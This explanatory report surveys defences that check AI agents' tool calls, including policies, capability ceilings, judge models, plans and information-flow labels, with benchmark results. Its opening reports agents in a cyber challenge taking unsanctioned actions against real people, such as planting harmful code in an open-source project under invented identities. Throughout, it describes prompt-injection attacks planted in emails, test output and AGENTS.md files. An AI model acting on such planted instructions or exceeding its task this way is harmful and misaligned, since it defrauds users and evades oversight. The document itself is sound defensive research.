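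Something similar has happened on the live internet. AISI ran one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions AISI recorded, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its cyber classifiers. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project and invented online identities to win approval for it.

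All these agents were working on hacking problems, so the frequencies say little about how often an invoice assistant would exceed its instructions.

### What an action check can miss

Permitted actions can combine to cause harm. The office assistant is allowed to read the firm's accounts and to email suppliers. If it copies a list of customers' debts into an email to a supplier, a check that assesses each call separately could approve both the reading and the sending. The check can instead examine the whole plan or take earlier steps into account, for example by holding any outgoing email once the assistant has opened confidential records. Holding emails would catch this leak but also delay legitimate messages, and someone has to foresee the dangerous combination.

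How easily an action can be checked also depends on its form. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that some browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, which reveal little about their purpose. A click on a "Confirm" button could approve a payment or close a cookie notice. Checking the request that the browser sends to the website provides more information, because the request identifies what the click does.

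A harder problem is that the check may lack information about what the user wanted. The developer of an ordinary phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent gets its task in a sentence that is often vague. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else there.

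If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, but by now the agent's context contains text written by strangers. If software used the whole context to set the new permissions, those strangers could influence what the agent is allowed to do. Clearing the context would be safer but would discard useful work. The issue may also refer to a second one, which a helpful agent would read too, so the software can't just forbid the agent to act on anything it finds.

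A check can be useful even when the software does not fully know what the user intends. The assistant should never pay an unverified account, whatever an employee requests, so a check can enforce that rule without knowing the request. In other cases, the software can ask the employee, though this takes time and may cause approval fatigue. Incomplete knowledge of the user's intention is still the most serious of the objections, because a better check cannot supply what the user never specified.

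Conditions may also change between the check and the action, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the check approves a payment of £8,200 to "the paper supplier", and the payment software looks up the account number a minute later. If someone changes the number during that minute, the approved payment goes to the wrong account. The approval should cover the exact call, including the account number, and lapse if any part of the call changes or too much time passes.

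Other changes don't alter the call. For example, a colleague might pay the same invoice while the assistant's payment is waiting for approval. The payment software can prevent a double payment by rechecking the invoice's status just before it sends the money and by accepting only one payment for each invoice number. This works because the firm controls the record of what it has paid. When the relevant facts are in somebody else's system, a second check shortens the time between checking and acting but cannot eliminate it.

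## How can an action be checked against rules, permissions and the user's request?

The simplest action check compares the proposed call with the format the tool expects. Ordinary code can do this without knowing anything about the task. Deciding whether a call is what the employee wanted takes much more judgement, and some designs give that work to a second language model. A check that uses judgement can handle more situations, but an attacker may also be able to manipulate it into approving a harmful call.

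### Rejecting malformed calls

A schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts. The office assistant's payment tool might require an invoice number, an eight-digit account number and an amount above zero, and accept no other fields. If the planner proposes to pay "about eight thousand pounds" or leaves out the account number, the software rejects the call with an error, and the planner can try again.

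Strict schemas also block some attacks. For example, a field that accepts only eight digits cannot hold a command. Dehghantanha describes attacks that add extra parameters to a call, or that exploit software that pastes an argument straight into a command. The survey cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks through which an outsider could run code on the machine.

But the criminal's account number also has eight digits, so the fraudulent payment passes. The undefended agents in the AgentDojo experiments below already used typed arguments, and fixed attacks still succeeded against them 27% to 52% of the time.

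### A written policy for the invoice

A policy restricts which tools the agent may use and which argument values it may pass to them. In Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the software ends the run, asks the user, or returns a message so that the planner can try something else.

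Once the assistant has found the invoice in the accounts system, a policy for the payment could look like this, in simplified notation:

```
forbid make_payment     when not (account in ["11112222"]), then ask an employee
allow  make_payment     when invoice == "4071" and amount <= 8200
allow  search_mailbox   when sender == "accounts@papersupplier.example"
allow  look_up_invoice  when supplier == "paper supplier"
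```

Suppose the planner proposes to pay £8,200 for invoice 4071 to account 11112222, which is the supplier's account in the firm's verified records. The software finds the two rules about payments and tests the forbidding rule first. That rule doesn't apply because the account is on the list. The allowing rule matches, so the payment runs.

Now suppose the planner proposes the same payment to the criminal's account, 99998888. The invoice and the amount still satisfy the allowing rule, but the forbidding rule takes precedence, so the software stops the payment and asks an employee. If the planner instead tries to email a customer, Progent blocks the call by default because no rule mentions the email tool.

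This comparison doesn't use a language model. The conditions cover only the arguments of the current call, so a rule can't depend on whether the firm has already paid the invoice.

The firm's employees can't write a new policy for every request either. Progent has a language model write the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything from outside. The model then proposes changes as the agent learns more. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read other emails and post. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Following it would also require a wider policy.

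Progent therefore applies policy changes automatically if they narrow the agent's permissions and requires approval for all others. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, tests this for every possible combination of arguments. Even if an attacker manipulates the model that writes the policy, the agent's permissions can't grow without approval. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents need policy languages of this sort, which let software formally analyse how a new policy changes an agent's privileges.

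Narrowing a policy can still do harm in the invoice case. The employee's request doesn't mention an account, so the first policy might allow payment to any account. After reading the criminal's email, the model could restrict payment to the account given in that email. The solver would correctly class this change as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without asking anyone. The policy would then permit the fraudulent payment and block the genuine one.

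The forbidding rule in the example prevents this if the firm fixes it in advance. Progent supports fixed rules for a whole organisation and checks them before the model's rules. The firm has to write the restriction as a ban. If it instead writes a rule allowing payments to verified accounts, a payment to any other account matches none of the fixed rules, and Progent checks it against the policy that the model wrote.

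On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the planner and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that task completion stayed close to the undefended level on both benchmarks. Three adaptive attacks, including text that told the policy writer to permit the attacker's tool, raised the attack success rate only slightly.

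In these tests, Progent accepted every proposed widening, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee against unapproved widening therefore had no effect, so the low rates come mainly from GPT-4o writing sensible policies. The first policy, with no later changes, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%.

Results from a competing team are less favourable. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates against Progent of 9.4% on AgentDojo and 15.8% on ASB. They used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which may explain part of the difference. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects more broadly that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that using a model to update the policies introduces new vulnerabilities. It recommends having a separate, isolated model evaluate each update. Progent's solver limits the damage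 from a manipulated update, but only if whoever approves updates that widen permissions sometimes refuses them.

Progent also does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. For example, an attacker might persuade a travel agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing.

### Permissions set before the agent reads anything

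CapScope, a system for coding agents, sets an upper limit on permissions before any outside text can influence them. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built it into the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop and executes its tool calls. Each permission, which they call a capability, combines a kind of action (reading, writing or running a command) with a scope, such as one folder. Suppose a developer asks an orchestrator to fix some failing tests:

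1. A separate model call reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code validates the prediction and turns it into a ceiling, the most that any agent may do during the task. The code freezes the ceiling before any agent opens a file, and gives the orchestrator its own set of permissions, which may only allow reading.
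3. When the orchestrator delegates work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent. The code may add some that the sub-agent's role requires, then drops anything outside the ceiling. Permission to write anywhere in the source folder might become permission to change one file.
4. Whenever an agent proposes a tool call, the code looks for a matching permission in that agent's own set. If there is none, it refuses the call.

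In the paper's notation, a permission is a pair Cap[e, φ], where e is a kind of action and φ is a test on the arguments. The permission covers a call only if the tool performs that kind of action and the arguments pass the test. A sub-agent can receive Cap[e, φ′] only if the ceiling contains some Cap[e, φ] whose test φ accepts all arguments that φ′ accepts. The test checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run the testing program pytest doesn't cover another command joined to it.

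Giving each agent its own permissions matters when the harmful action looks ordinary. In Bouras and colleagues' example, a malicious test prints an official-looking notice asking for a new signing key to be put in one of the source files. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads this notice but has no permission to write. Another sub-agent can write to the source folder because the repair requires it. A single policy for the whole task would have to let both sub-agents write there.

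An agent can carry out only actions allowed by permissions that come from the trusted starting information. Text in a file may change what an agent proposes, but it can't expand those permissions. This guarantee holds only if the harness intercepts every call, its tests are correct, the agents can't alter their permissions, and no file contents reach the model that predicts the permissions.

Bouras and colleagues name several problems that CapScope isn't meant to solve. An agent can still misuse a permission it needs. CapScope doesn't keep data secret, since an agent may read something and then write it elsewhere, and search commands can reach files outside the agent's reading scope. Running an approved test also runs the project's own code, so the agent still needs a sandbox. File names could carry an injection into the first step, which the experiments did not test.

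In the experiments, agents running qwen3.5-flash repaired five small Python projects. The researchers planted a fixed instruction for each project in one of five places, such as the README or the test output, and ran each combination three times. They compared CapScope with unrestricted agents, a fixed list of forbidden actions, and a single policy written for each task.

| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Repair completed | Mean time |
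|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 runs | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary project operations. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, so the improvement came from the check and not from more careful planning by the model. Agents often tried again after being refused, which increased the running time.

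All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of agent instructions that the software loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that a sub-agent may receive broader permissions than its work requires, or that planted text may influence which permissions the orchestrator requests for it. An adaptive attacker could target those requests, but the experiments used only fixed attacks.

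In two of the seven failed repairs, the ceiling was too low because the prediction had left out the permission to write the fix. In two others, the sub-agent that ran the tests proposed the right change, but the proposal never reached the sub-agent that could write. The remaining three passed their tests but ran out of time.

In the office, the payments sub-agent's permissions would be hard to set this way, because the software has to fix them before anyone opens the email, and the invoice number and amount aren't available until then. The software could limit payments to the supplier's verified account and set a maximum amount.

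Many requests leave such gaps. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies the 60 user tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Only 18 specify everything the agent needs, while 30 leave some arguments open and 12 leave open what the agent should do. For those 42 tasks, no software could work out exact permissions from the request alone. The share may be lower in ordinary use, because AgentDyn's designers wanted open-ended tasks.

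### Judging whether a step helps the user

A model judge can interpret a vague request where a fixed rule cannot. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses one to test whether each step contributes to something the user asked for, regardless of whether the step looks harmful. The judge extracts the user's goals from the conversation, then finds every instruction in the planner's messages, tool calls and tool results. It scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each goal.

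A step can score well without completing the task. For example, if the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score. When an instruction's scores add up to zero, Task Shield sends the planner a warning and a reminder of the user's goals. If the instruction is a tool call, Task Shield also blocks it.

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both planner and judge. The strongest of their three fixed attacks succeeded 47.69% of the time without a defence and 2.07% with Task Shield. Task Shield also raised the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%, and raised it slightly when there was no attack. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 27.19% to 2.23%. The researchers ran each task only once.

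The weakest result with GPT-4o was in banking, where 6.25% of attacks still succeeded. A payment to the criminal's account would be difficult for this judge to stop, because the employee did ask the agent to pay the supplier and the judge has no information about who owns the account. Similarly, if a user asks the agent to "complete my to-do list" and an attacker has added an item to the list, that item contributes to the user's goal as much as the others do.

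Task Shield also assumes that the user's goal is acceptable. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model before each tool call, includes tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which users ask agents to commit fraud or harass people. A judge that only compares each step with the user's goal would have no basis for stopping those agents.

The judge is itself a language model that reads untrusted text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks could fool it, but their experiments don't show how often this would happen.

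### Checking the plan or checking each call

These checks can all examine one call at a time. Software can also check the whole plan before the agent starts, which makes it easier to spot harmful combinations of calls, such as reading customers' debts and then emailing a supplier. Christodorescu and colleagues describe agents that first write the task as a short program, so that standard analysis tools can trace its steps and where its data goes before anything runs. If the agent makes the plan before it reads any outside text, instructions planted in that text can't influence the plan.

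DRIFT, the system by Li and colleagues, starts with such a plan. A model uses the user's request to list the expected tool calls and their arguments. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the software can then stop a booking from London to New York, even though both use the same tool.

Li and colleagues added the parts of DRIFT one by one to a GPT-4o-mini agent and tested each version on AgentDojo with a fixed attack.

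| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Plan, with a judge for departures from it | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Plan, judge and removal of planted instructions | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but it also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack by about a third. The losses came mainly from tasks with three or more steps, where the agent is more likely to discover something that changes what it should do. For example, the accounts system might show that the paper supplier split its order between two invoices. The assistant would then need a lookup that was not in the plan.

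Refusing the extra lookup might leave the task unfinished, but if the agent makes a new plan from everything it has read, planted text could influence that plan. In *VIGIL*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues argue that static protections cut agents off from the feedback they need to adapt. They propose letting the planner consider tentative steps and verifying them before they take effect.

DRIFT automatically approves unplanned calls that only read information. If an unplanned call would change data or affect someone outside the system, a judge model checks whether it fits the user's request. A call that doesn't fit goes to the user for approval. In the experiment, the judge restored about 15 percentage points of task completion, but the attack success rate rose from 2.14% to 5.41%.

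This kind of hybrid handles the clear cases in code, so it uses the judge less often. Whether it also misses fewer attacks depends on how often the rules and the judge fail on the same cases. The rules also determine which calls skip the judge. If the invoice plan takes the account number from the supplier's email, the fraudulent payment follows the plan and is not sent to the judge. Unplanned reading can also be risky, because opening a web address can pass on any information the address contains.

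*AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks that force them to change their plans as they go. Li and colleagues found that every defence they tried performed poorly, although DRIFT best balanced security and task completion. Three of DRIFT's researchers also helped create AgentDyn. CaMeL, a defence that builds a fixed program from the request, completed none of the tasks. Its attack success rate was zero, which would have looked perfect without the task results. *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools, which may partly explain this failure to complete tasks.

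The AgentDojo results for GPT-4o can't be used to rank the checks because the three teams measured quite different attack success rates for the undefended model. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with Progent, from 51.7% to 1.7% with DRIFT and from 47.69% to 2.07% with Task Shield. Li and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on DRIFT with GPT-4o-mini, and the success rate stayed at about 2%. Both attacks targeted the part that removes planted instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how well the judge would resist an attacker who targeted it.

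### Asking a person to approve the action

When neither a rule nor a model can settle a case, the software can hold the action and ask a person. It may ask for approval of a single call, as in DRIFT, or of a wider permission, as in Progent. Permissions are harder to review because they also cover later calls. An employee who lets the assistant "make payments" to finish one invoice may have allowed it to pay anyone. In an interactive version of CapScope, the user could add one missing permission through a channel that the planner can't use.

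Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates, which would keep the number of requests manageable. With manual approval, the attack success rate fell to zero. However, Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments without restricting the recipient and would reject any malicious address. Even this reviewer could prevent few additional attacks, because the success rate was only 1.0% when Progent accepted every update that widened its permissions.

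The other experiments provide even less evidence about real reviewers. Li and colleagues treated every request for approval as a refusal. Bouras and colleagues switched approval off and did not measure how long people would take or what they would choose. None of these results shows how often a busy employee would approve a harmful payment. However, Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on real agent systems and identified the human as a weak link in two of them.

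Even people who pay attention may miss some attacks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think that people would also struggle to tell the two apart without knowing in advance which to trust.

An employee who sees only "Pay the paper supplier £8,200?" will probably say yes. The approval request should show the new account number next to the verified one and state that the new number came from an email. Ordinary code should assemble this information, because a planner that has read the criminal's email might repeat its explanation for the change.

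## How can the origin of data decide whether an action is allowed?

An employee who approves a payment needs to know that the new account number came from an email, and software can also use that fact directly. If every piece of data carries a label recording its origin, a rule can refuse any payment whose account number came from outside the firm. Unlike rules that check only the values in a call, such as Progent's, this rule doesn't need a list of permitted accounts, but it depends on accurate labels for everything the agent reads.

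Security researchers call this technique information-flow control, and it is much older than language models. *SPA* (2026) traces its two halves to classic computer security models. The Biba model stops untrustworthy data from influencing important actions, and the Bell–LaPadula model stops secrets from reaching unauthorised people.

### Two labels and how they combine

The integrity label has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The employee's request is trusted, and an email from outside is untrusted. When software combines several pieces of data, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A summary of nine internal memos and one outside email is untrusted, even if the email contributed only one word.

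The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Only people who may read every input may read the result, so the software takes the intersection of the inputs' readers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this combination with the symbol ⊔:

```
T ⊔ T = T        T ⊔ U = U        U ⊔ U = U
{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}
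```

A full label pairs a trust level with a set of permitted readers, such as (U, {B, C}). When the agent combines data, the label on the result can't be more trusted or allow more readers than the label on any of the inputs, so an attacker can't remove a label by having the agent summarise or translate the text.

Labels describe where data came from, not whether it is true. A mistake in the firm's own records is therefore labelled trusted, while an account number from a stranger's email is labelled untrusted even if it is correct.

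### How FIDES handles text without reading it

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built these labels into a planner called FIDES. Its loop works like this:

1. Code wrapped around each tool labels the data that the tool returns, either as a whole or field by field. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public.
2. The software keeps a label for the planner's context, which combines the labels of everything the planner has read.
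3. Whatever the model writes next receives the label of the whole context, because the software can't reliably tell which passages influenced the model.
4. Before running a tool call, ordinary code tests the labels of the call and its arguments against that tool's policy. If the test fails, the tool doesn't run.
5. The result of a permitted call inherits the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read. So does anything the tool writes.

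With these steps alone, an agent that read one outside email could do very little afterwards. To avoid this, when a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as `#email`. The planner can use that name in a later tool call, and the software fills in the contents when it runs the call, so the planner can forward an email without reading it.

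If the task requires information in the email, the planner can send the variable and a question to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable, which is also untrusted. An instruction planted in the email can distort the second model's answer but can't make that model call a tool. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

Sometimes the planner needs the content of a text to choose the next step. It can then open the variable, and the planner's context takes on the untrusted label.

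A narrower option is to restrict the second model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. The planner might receive a yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting, without receiving the email. FIDES records the type in the label, so a policy can permit actions based on an untrusted yes or no while refusing those based on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues left this option out of their benchmark tests.

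### The policies

One policy covers consequential actions, such as payments. Suppose the planner calls a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ. The label ℓ_f belongs to the decision to make the call, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ belong to the arguments. The call may run only if:

```
ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, any set of readers)
```

In other words, the decision and every argument must come entirely from trusted data.

The other policy covers tools that send information. A call may run only if every recipient is already allowed to read the data, or R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers. An attacker might still trick the agent into sending a message, but only to people allowed to read it.

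This would stop the assistant from emailing a list of customers' debts to a supplier, because only the firm's finance staff may read the list. But in their experiments, Costa and colleagues let most sending tools run if the call satisfied either policy. A planner that had read nothing untrusted could send the list, because the user is assumed to have intended it. This is a reasonable defence against injection, but it offers no protection if the planner makes a mistake.

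### The invoice with labels at every step

Suppose the payment tool has the policy for consequential actions. The labels in the fraud would be:

| Step | Integrity | Permitted readers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for this morning's invoice to be paid | Trusted | Anyone | |
| The planner searches the mailbox | Trusted | Anyone | Runs |
| The software stores the supplier's email as `#email` | Untrusted | Firm's staff and supplier | Hidden from planner |
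| The second model extracts account 99998888 as `#account` | Untrusted | Firm's staff and supplier | Hidden from planner |
| The planner looks up the supplier in the accounts system and finds £8,200 due | Trusted | Finance staff | Runs |
| The planner proposes paying £8,200 to `#account` | Decision and amount trusted, account untrusted, so untrusted overall | Finance staff | Refused |
| The planner proposes paying £8,200 to the account on record | Trusted | Finance staff | Runs |

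The code compares labels and never interprets the email, so it can refuse without recognising an attack. Even if the criminal rewords the message or leaves out any instruction, the account number will still be untrusted. The code would also refuse an honest supplier's new account number, so somebody still has to telephone.

The planner must also be careful about which data it uses in lookups. If it searched the accounts system using an invoice number from the email, the result would also be labelled untrusted, and the policy would block even the payment to the genuine account.

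If the accounts system stores labels with its data, the policy also blocks the payment when the assistant has already copied the false number into the supplier's record.

However, this protection depends on the exact policy. In the experiments, the policy for sending money checked only the decision to make the call and ignored the labels of the arguments. Under that policy, the payment to `#account` would run, because the planner never opened the email and so made its decision in a trusted context. The tested settings would protect a firm against emails that persuade the planner to make a payment, but not against an email with false details for a payment the employee had requested.

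### What FIDES achieved

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using an attack written with knowledge of the agent's tool names. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, they counted no successes against either planner. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text in variables mainly lets the agent complete more tasks while the checks are on.

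The table gives the share of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack.

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic, no checks (GPT-4o) | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks (GPT-4o) | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks (GPT-4o) | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| FIDES, with checks (o1) | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

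Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES beat a basic planner with the same checks by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. But an undefended planner averaged 84% across the four areas with either model, while FIDES averaged 50% with GPT-4o and 61% with o1. Many of the banking failures were intended, because some tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

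The count of zero attacks also has limits. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the test could not reveal labelling mistakes. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with checks, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. Across the planners, they did not count attacks that the software had in fact blocked, actions that their policies allowed, or injections that only changed the text shown to the user, such as a travel recommendation. The result shows that FIDES enforces its policies reliably, but not that a firm would choose the right ones.

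Variables can also greatly increase token use. In tests on agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a FIDES-based planner added 29.6 times the undefended agent's token use, because it runs again with the full history at every step. A planner based on CaMeL, which writes its program in advance, added 1.88 times the undefended agent's use. Microsoft nevertheless considers FIDES ready for developers and announced its release in the company's Agent Framework in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

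### Measuring how often a person has to step in

Some of FIDES's designers argue that judging agents by task completion makes information-flow control look worse than it is. In practice, many agents without this control ask the user to approve every consequential action. A benchmark usually records the task as completed and ignores the approvals the agent would have needed. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues therefore count these approvals in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

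Let τ be one run of the agent and v(τ) the number of calls in it that fail the policy check and so need a person. The researchers define two measures:

```
human load = sum of v(τ) over all successfully completed tasks
TCR@k      = share of all tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k
```

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without any help.

Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner can see the label on its own context and can find the policy that applies in the tool descriptions. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which changes their label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

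These are the AgentDojo results with the small reasoning model o3-mini. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential call.

| Agent | Completed without help | Human load |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels and checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA had a human load of 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% compared with 75.7%). PRUDENTIA also stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, without needing any approvals. However, the user's tasks in WASP consist of commenting on a post or voting for it, which the agent can do without reading what strangers have written.

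The measures count all interventions equally, although an endorsement can be much riskier than an approval. If an employee endorses the supplier's email, the criminal's account number becomes trusted data, and the payment then runs without asking the employee again. An employee who approves the payment at least sees where the money is going. The experiments involved no human participants and assumed that a reviewer would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest that it should show the labels and the data's origin.

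### Letting a compiler check the agent's code

FIDES checks labels while the agent is running, whereas TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), checks for forbidden data flows before anything runs. The agent writes a short program in the language Scala instead of making separate tool calls. A compiler, which translates programs into runnable form, rejects any program that could send classified data to the wrong place.

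Access to a file, a website or another tool comes from a value in the program, known as a capability. The compiler keeps track of which capabilities each function can use. TACIT wraps confidential data in a container called `Classified`, and the agent's program can process the contents only through an operation called `map`. This accepts only pure functions, which have no capabilities and so can't write a file or send a message. In simplified form:

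```
val debts = readClassified("customer_debts.txt")
debts.map(text => text.toUpperCase)   // accepted: the result stays classified
debts.map(text => email.send(text))   // rejected: the function can send email
```

The planner never sees the contents. If it prints a classified value, it gets a row of asterisks, while the user sees the real text through a separate channel. A trusted model on the firm's own computers can summarise the data, but the summary stays in the container. The protection therefore holds even if the planner is trying to steal the data.

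Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with two planners on a software project containing secret files. Each planner went through 131 trials: 120 with a planted injection and 11 in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. With the container, neither planner revealed a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets safe in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%, but MiniMax revealed them in 8 of the 11 trials with a malicious user.

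Writing code did not make the agents noticeably worse at their work. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repairs, MiniMax completed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

TACIT protects secrets better than decisions, because outside text can still influence the planner's program as long as the program stays within its granted capabilities. An assistant with permission to make payments could write a valid program that pays the criminal. The firm could prevent this by defining the payment function to accept only account values created from the verified supplier record. The compiler would then reject a program that used an account number from an email.

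The compiler doesn't check programs that the agent starts outside Scala, so they need a sandbox. TACIT also doesn't stop leaks through timing, for example when a program takes longer if a secret has a particular value. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) instead combines typed code with labels that the software enforces at run time, so a sub-agent that has read untrusted data can keep using the tools its label permits.

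### When the labels are wrong or incomplete

Somebody has to decide which sources to trust. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a firm might trust authenticated emails from known suppliers. But in the invoice fraud, the criminal writes from the supplier's real mailbox. The email would pass authentication and be labelled trusted, and the policy would allow the payment.

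Many existing tools don't label their results. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) treats such results as unknown. The agent may carry the data through intermediate steps but can't use it in an action that requires trust until approved code has given it a definite label. The developer limits in advance how permissive that label can be.

Checking labels at the wrong moment can also cause a leak. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in a single call. A check based only on what the agent has already read would find nothing confidential and allow the call. APPA works out what the label would be after the ledger is read, and checks that label before the tool runs.

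Information can also leak through the agent's choices. If the assistant emails a supplier only when the firm's balance is low, the email's arrival reveals something about the balance, whatever the email contains. FIDES controls the data that tools copy or send, but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

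Integrity labels can miss indirect influences. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL's software can leave a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined that value.

### When labels spread too far

Because labels only become stricter, a long task can end with almost everything labelled untrusted or confidential, which researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using groups of agents working on tasks of 20 tool calls. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that handled the data kept that label for the rest of the task. They measured the share of calls that introduced or ran under a sensitive label.

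With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through one orchestrator increased this share by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal network, in which agents that needed each other's results communicated directly. The orchestrator picked up the label of everything it passed on. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread of labels, but in densely connected networks the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

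Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped, which supports having a separate payments sub-agent. Labels still spread in the ideal network, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to relax them. They ran no language models, and their measure probably overstates how much labels would restrict agents in practice, since a real policy would permit many calls made under a sensitive label.

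Another response is to track influence more precisely. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually affected a tool call and keeps only their labels. Under a policy like FIDES's, it blocked all 34 attack calls from AgentDojo, although it failed to preserve the labels of a small share of the attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests going further by replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information each output carries about its sources. Either approach lets the agent do more, but makes security depend partly on an estimate.

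### When the task requires acting on untrusted text

Some tasks can be completed only if outside text influences the plan. If an employee asks the assistant to do the jobs listed in an email, the planner has to know what those jobs are. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks.

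Restricting the second model's answer to a fixed format helps keep out planted instructions, but not a false account number. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in APPA, which can have a temporary copy of the agent read untrusted text and return only an answer in a fixed format. A manipulated copy could return a false answer in the correct format, so the developer has to decide separately whether to trust the answer.

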